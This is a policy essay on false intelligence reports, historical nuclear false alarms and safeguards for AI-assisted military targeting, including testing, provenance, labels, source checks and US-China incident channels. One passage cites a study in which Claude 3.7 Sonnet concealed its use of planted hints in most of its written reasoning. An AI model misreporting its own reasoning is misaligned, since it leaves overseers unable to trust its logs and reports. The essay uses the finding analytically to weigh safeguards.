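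Accounts of the danger differ widely. Russia Matters, a research project on Russia, quotes an American expert who wrote in 2013 that "a global nuclear war almost started by mistake". It also notes that Pavel Podvig, a leading specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks others have seriously exaggerated the risk. The sceptics are more convincing. Russia's relations with the United States were fairly good, and no account shows that Yeltsin came close to ordering anything. Much of the drama comes from his remark the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. His war in Chechnya was going badly, and he had reason to show that he was in control.

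### The Soviet report of May 1967

On 13 May 1967, Soviet officials told Egypt through several channels that Israel had massed 10 to 12 brigades on the Syrian border and would soon attack. The report was false. Egypt had a defence pact with Syria, and the next day President Gamal Abdel Nasser put his army on alert and began to send troops into the Sinai peninsula, towards Israel.

This false report was easy to check. Nasser's chief of staff, General Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Damascus on 14 May and looked at aerial photographs from the previous two days, which showed nothing unusual. UN observers on the border found no build-up either, and Secretary-General U Thant published their finding on 19 May. Israel invited the Soviet ambassador to see for himself, but he refused.

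The crisis grew anyway. Egypt demanded that UN peacekeepers leave Sinai, and on 22 May it closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said it would treat a closure as an act of war. On 5 June, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and the Six-Day War began.

It is still unclear why the Soviets passed on the report, and the relevant Soviet files are mostly closed. They may have invented it so that Egypt would protect Syria's shaky, pro-Moscow government. They may also have believed it. Israeli leaders had publicly threatened Syria that week over guerrilla raids, and a report that Israel might attack could have turned into a report that its troops were already in place. There is much better evidence that the troops were not there, because Egyptian, UN and Israeli accounts agree.

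The report probably explains why Egypt mobilised on 14 May. It explains the later steps much less well, since Nasser closed the straits a week after his own general, Fawzi, had found no sign of the supposed Israeli brigades. Fawzi wrote in his memoirs that he came to doubt that the brigades were the main reason for the mobilisation. Other Arab governments had mocked Nasser for hiding behind the peacekeepers, and sending the army into Sinai made him popular at once. Withdrawing the army because of a mistaken report would have been humiliating.

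The false report also led to real mobilizations. Within days, Egypt had a large army on Israel's border, and Israel called up reserves that it could not keep away from their jobs for long. By the end of May, each side feared the other on the basis of fairly accurate intelligence, so correcting the Soviet claim would not have calmed either side. War in June 1967 seems much less likely without the claim, but another trigger might well have followed, since Israel and Syria had already fought an air battle in April in which Israel shot down six Syrian jets.

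### Why some errors stopped and one did not

| Case | False belief | Evidence against it | Time | Political tension | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1967 | Israeli brigades near Syria | Photographs, UN observers | Three weeks | High | Mobilisation, then war |
| November 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Satellites and radars | Minutes | Moderate | Aircraft took off, then returned |
| June 1980 | 2 to 200 missiles | Satellites and radars | Minutes | High | Bomber crews started engines |
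| September 1983 | 5 missiles | Size of the attack, later the radars | Minutes | Very high | Superiors accepted Petrov's doubt |
| November 1983 | An exercise might hide an attack | Spies and intercepts in NATO | Days | Very high | Some units on alert |
| January 1995 | A missile from the sea | The rocket's path | Minutes | Low | Yeltsin received the launch case |

More time does not necessarily make a false report less dangerous. The only case here that ended in war was also the slowest to unfold. A false missile warning is disproved within about half an hour, when no missiles land, but no comparable event disproves a report of hidden troops or cargo. If the troops do not attack on the expected day, a government can conclude that its own mobilisation deterred them.

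Independent evidence was available in every case. In the missile alarms, it reached officers who could act on it and lost nothing by accepting it. Calling back bomber crews was routine, and the public usually learned of an alarm later, if at all. Nasser, however, had mobilised in front of the whole Arab world and would have lost face by reversing course. Fawzi's finding was as clear as any radar reading, but by then Nasser was no longer asking whether the original report was true.

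Chatham House, a London research institute, compares Petrov, Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket as examples of human judgement under uncertainty. Judgement mattered for Petrov and Perroots, but in 1979 a thoughtful officer with only the screen to go on would have had good reason to believe the attack was real. The main evidence that the alarm was false came from checking the sensors directly. Doubters also need superiors who listen. Petrov's did, but Fawzi's did not, nor did those of Captain Herrick, who questioned the second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

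Political tension changes how people read an alarm, even though Petrov's superiors stayed calm in one of the worst months of the Cold War. Their sensor was doubtful, and the attack it reported was implausibly small. It is unknown how the same officers would have reacted in 1983 to a picture as convincing as the one on American screens in 1979.

The false report on the Chinese ship in 2026 is more like the 1967 case than the missile alarms. It was a written claim about something hidden, it came from a source that seemed reliable, and no event would have exposed it before the boarding. The important difference is that in 2026 officials checked the report before committing themselves in public.

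### What near misses can prove

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, is the best-known pessimistic reading of past false alarms. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. Adding safeguards can make such a system more complex and its operators less careful.

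On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported that a real missile was heading for Florida, and learned of their error when nothing exploded. Seventeen years later, NORAD again mistook test data for an attack. It then moved its tests to a separate building, but within seven months a faulty chip caused a different kind of false alarm. Sagan, who describes the 1962 case, concludes from this pattern that organisations mostly fix the last failure, and that luck has contributed more to nuclear safety than officials admit.

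These events can also be read optimistically. Machines failed, but people and other sensors detected the errors, and nobody launched a weapon. The Senate report counted 147 false alarms, and officers dealt correctly with all of them. On this reading, that record makes the safeguards easier to trust than if they had never been tested.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war does little to show whether the yearly risk of a false alarm causing one has been 0.1 percent or 1 percent. About 66 years have passed since the first missile-warning radars began work. The chance of getting through all of them without such a war would be about 94 percent at the lower risk (0.999^66) and about 52 percent at the higher. This outcome is therefore only 1.8 times as likely at the lower risk, and someone who first thought the two risks equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 35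 percent. The record does count against much higher risks. At 3 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without such a war falls to 13 percent.

Even that calculation may understate the risk. If a false alarm had led to a war that killed nearly everyone, few people would be left to study the record, so people who study it will nearly always find that no such war has happened. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. The problem matters less for smaller wars, because survivors can study what went wrong, as they did after 1967.

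A near miss also tests only the safeguards it reaches. Suppose a false alarm has to pass four levels of command, each of which lets through one in ten. If the levels judge independently, one false alarm in 10,000 gets through all four, but if each level accepts whatever the level below has accepted, one in ten does. Petrov stopped his alarm at the lowest level, so his case doesn't show whether the levels judge independently. The 1995 alarm is more informative because it reached the president, but it was a single event in a calm year.

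Finally, the known cases are not a random sample. Governments keep some false alarms secret, and writers retell the most frightening ones. Lists of near misses also leave out the cases in which safeguards failed, because false reports that led to war are covered in books about the causes of those wars. Near misses are therefore better evidence of how errors arise than of how often they will end in disaster. They show that test data can be mistaken for an attack, that the same mistake can appear on several screens, and that a correct denial can have no effect even when it arrives in time.

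## Safeguards and how well they work

People caught the errors in 1979 and 1980, and the one involving the Chinese ship in 2026, only after aircraft had taken off or bomber crews had started their engines. Catching an error earlier causes less disruption, and the rival may never see any sign of it. The first chance to catch an error is when someone enters a record in a database.

### Dates and origins on records

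A site's record can include the source of its information and when someone last examined the site itself. Software can then warn a planner that nobody has examined a building for seven years. This safeguard catches stale entries and makes wrong matches easier to trace, but it doesn't catch entries that were false from the start or recent pictures that an analyst misread.

The evidence from Minab is mixed. Palantir's new check for inconsistencies has reportedly found some, so warnings about them are possible. But CNN's sources said that the databases had flagged old records before the strike and that commanders approved targets anyway.

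A warning that a record is old is easy to ignore if it appears on most records. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have records more than five years old. A rule that blocks a strike on any of them until someone has spent half an hour checking a new image would be much harder to ignore, but the checks would take 300 hours. A headquarters could manage that in the weeks before a planned campaign, but not on the campaign's first morning.

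Agencies also have to record where their data came from. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* summarises an audit of a Homeland Security tool that detects personal information. The department had fully adopted four of 11 recommended practices. The two it had not adopted at all were documenting the data's sources and assessing the data's reliability.

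### Tests in field conditions

Testing catches mistakes that a model makes regularly, provided the test conditions resemble those of actual use. The Air Force's missile-finding program seemed to work well until testers changed the sensor and its viewing angle.

The rarer an error is, the more test cases it takes to find. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, that chance falls to 5 percent at about 300 cases, so 300 cases without a mistake are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

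Testing a model on 3,000 cases is still possible under Secretary Hegseth's rule that new commercial models must reach users within 30 days. If an expert needs 15 minutes to establish the right answer for each case, the work takes 750 hours, or about 19 working days for a team of five. The team could reuse the answers for the next model if it kept them secret.

The Pentagon may not have enough staff to apply its own safeguards. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the department's "Responsible AI" policy. The division in charge of that policy, whose tasks include testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to hire more people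 during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The council where the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the full report, adds that the Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, where much intelligence work takes place.

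These findings are about staff and plans, and GAO did not measure how often the software is wrong. Ten projects cannot represent the department's 378, and some were at an early stage. A team that has identified risks may also be more careful than one that reports none. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared.

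Testing rules for weapons in general have gaps too. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports GAO's finding that Pentagon policies did not describe specific processes for applying leading test practices. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend more funding to test AI systems that contribute to decisions to use force, including before that framework is ready.

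### Labels and the standards for intelligence reports

American agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the intelligence failures over Iraq. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, including how old the information is. They must also explain their uncertainty and separate the underlying intelligence from their assumptions and judgements. The directive assigns numerical ranges to words of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Directive 206 requires source citations, so that a reader can find the original documents. The main versions of both directives date from 2015, years before analysts had chatbots.

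An analyst who followed these standards would have marked the nuclear link in the report on the Chinese ship as a judgement and explained how it came about. However, both directives govern finished analysis. Other rules cover raw reports from collectors, and it is unclear which kind the false report was.

Checking whether a report meets the standards is difficult. In 2019, Marcoci and colleagues found that individual reviewers did not apply the standards reliably and that combining several reviewers' ratings worked better.

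The American rule that came closest to addressing this problem was part of National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. Its accompanying framework prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence "based solely on AI outputs" without a warning that readers would recognise. It also prohibited them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had passed rigorous testing and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

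Three Democratic senators have criticised the Trump administration for revoking the memorandum, according to Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*. The article does not date the revocation. If the framework still applied in spring 2026, it failed to prevent the unlabelled report in the Chinese case. The analyst could also have argued that the report did not rest "solely" on AI, since it drew on a manifest and intercepts. A stricter rule would require a label wherever a model supplied a claim that appears in none of its sources.

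Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to The Indian Express. One source said there was little clear guidance on how to keep AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or friendly troops.

On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance requiring the language models it buys to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The guidance is mainly meant to enforce President Trump's order against "woke AI", but this clause could be useful for intelligence. A model that met it might have expressed doubt about the ship's cargo, though the clause would not stop a second program from deleting that doubt when rewriting the answer as a report.

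Labels can also make readers distrust accurate reports. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. A general label therefore lowers trust without helping readers find errors.

A label identifying reports as AI-assisted becomes less informative as more people use AI. If all false reports and nine in ten sound ones carry the label, seeing it raises the odds that a report is false by only about 11%. Marking the specific sentences that a model inferred is more useful because it shows the reader what to check.

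### A return to the original source

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship when they checked the report against the intelligence behind it. This kind of check catches invented facts, missing caveats and false links, whatever caused them. In the freighter example, it would take only minutes.

Checking a claim against its original source does not catch the error if the source itself is false. A smuggler can label a crate of missile parts "pumps", and the documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. The check also fails if secrecy prevents the reviewer from seeing the source, as it did for the senators who voted on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution. The Chinese case is strong evidence that the check can work, but one case is not enough to tell how often it does.

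This check would depend less on luck if a rule required someone other than the writer of a report to open the cited documents and confirm that they contain the claim before any boarding or strike that relies on the report. A signature on the report is not a substitute for this step. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions.

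### Directive 3000.09 and the gap for decision support

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service.

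Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the Iran war began, argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Oddly, it covers a weapon that finds possible targets and points them out to its operator, but not a separate platform, such as Maven, that makes the same suggestions.

They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI helped select the target or recommend force. The system would also log its outputs and reasoning, lawyers would review the software as they review weapons, and an operator would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.

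Logs seem the most clearly worthwhile of these proposals because they cost little and could settle disputes, such as whether Maven's users saw the warnings about old records. A model's written reasoning is a less reliable record. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this only about 25 percent of the time.

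Reviewing every target at every stage would take a lot of time. With four stages and 15 minutes per review, 1,000 targets would require 1,000 hours. Officers under pressure would probably treat many of these reviews as formalities.

Decision support is already subject to the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether a person or software proposed it. But that duty does not require anyone to test the software beforehand on old records or in new terrain.

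International talks have a similar gap. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that the global debate has focused mostly on autonomous weapons. Those weapons operate only during an attack, but decision support can also shape earlier stages, when staff choose objectives and draw up target lists. Rules about the moment of firing therefore apply too late to prevent many decision-support errors.

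Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision support to the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. The existing talks already have diplomats and a routine, but adding a second subject could slow them further. A new process could deal with intelligence errors directly but would have to build support from nothing.

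Broader efforts on military AI have produced only voluntary commitments. The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI that December. At the next REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

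### Independent confirmation

Checking a report against its source shows whether the report matches the evidence. A second source helps show whether the evidence itself is true, and is the best protection against decoys, forgeries and faulty sensors. Satellites and radars served as that second source in the false missile alarms.

The usual rule of waiting for two sources fails when both repeat the same earlier source. Software could help by recording the sources of each document. For the freighter, it would link the newspaper article to the allied official, and the allied report to the agency's report. It could then trace these links and show that all three documents had one origin. It would miss connections that nobody recorded. For example, it could not detect that two agencies had used the same language model unless each report named the model.

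Independent evidence may also be unavailable. Satellite images cannot show what is inside a crate, and sending someone to the port may take days. A commander then has to decide how much to risk on one uncertain source, and can often choose a step that is easier to reverse, such as following the ship.

### Contact with the other state

Once forces are moving, a message to the other government may still prevent a wrong reaction. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that US aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet leaders could otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

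A hotline works only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had already suspended a hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little.

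In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement matters because the two governments seldom agree on limits for military AI. But it is not binding, and it covers only the final decision. It does not address errors like the one in 1979, when people controlled the American nuclear forces but false data on their screens created the danger.

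The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents at Trump and Xi's summit in September 2026, according to the White House account in *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. When EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the next round of talks was due on 17 November, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

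The AI incident channel planned by the US and China may not cover false intelligence reports. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

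In the case of the Chinese ship, the Americans had nothing to report until they discovered the error, and they could then simply cancel the boarding. The channel would have helped if they had discovered the error an hour later, after sailors had boarded.

Military contacts suit such a case better. On 2 and 3 November 2026, American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington for the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention. UA.News reports that they discussed additional channels and faster exchange of information, but the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements.

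A call about the freighter would face the problem Fearon described, since its owner would deny carrying weapons whether or not there were any on board. The call would be more useful if the other side could offer something that can be checked. China could, for example, agree to let inspectors from a third country open the crates at the next port.

### Inquiries after an error

An inquiry can prevent later errors, though it comes too late for the people already harmed. In a letter of 21 September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the Minab strike and the aborted boarding. They also wanted investigators to look for other serious, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting. That search could be the most valuable part of the inquiry, because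 the error rate can't be estimated from two cases that reached the press.

The senators also wrote that strong standards should ensure that no distributed intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No standard can ensure that, and reports written entirely by people would contain errors too. A more realistic aim is to catch the errors that could lead to the use of force.

No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry in response by mid-November. Brest (2026) reports in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* that in June the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the aid agency USAID had already begun a broad review of the war. That review could cover both cases. The draft defence bills that would force the release of the Minab report might produce answers sooner.

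### Speed and the cost of checking

The Pentagon has a serious case against more checks. If a missile launcher escapes while an officer looks for a second source, its missiles may kill soldiers or civilians an hour later. Delays in buying software can also lead to deaths if the software would have reduced mistakes. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years" unacceptable.

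Hegseth complained about how long the Pentagon takes to adopt a system. The department can shorten that process without shortening the time an officer takes to check a target. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", because testing also shows users where a system works.

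For individual targets, commanders can match the check to the stakes. Suppose that 5 percent of targets are wrong and that a two-hour check finds 80 percent of the errors. The check then prevents, on average, 4 percent of the deaths that would follow if the target were wrong. These invented cases compare that benefit with the cost of waiting:

| Target | Deaths if the target is wrong | Expected deaths the check prevents | Expected deaths from the delay |
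|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher in open desert | 5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Command post in a city | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Old naval building in a town | 150 | 6 | 0.1 |

The commander should strike the launcher without the check but wait for the check before striking the naval building. The choice is close for the command post, and a faster check would make waiting the better option. If software cut the check to 30 minutes without making it less thorough, the expected deaths from the delay might fall to about 0.5.

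The sorting itself can go wrong. If staff estimate the stakes from a database that lists a school as a naval building, they will expect few civilian deaths and skip the check. They should sort targets by facts that do not depend on how the database labels them, such as how close the nearest homes are and when someone last examined the site.

Time pressure is also weakest for many of the targets that most need a check. If 200 of the 1,000 targets for the first day of a planned campaign each needed a two-hour check, five officers could finish in ten working days before the campaign began. A building will still be there after the check. A ship at 15 knots covers only 30 nautical miles in two hours, and a navy can follow it while someone reads the manifest.
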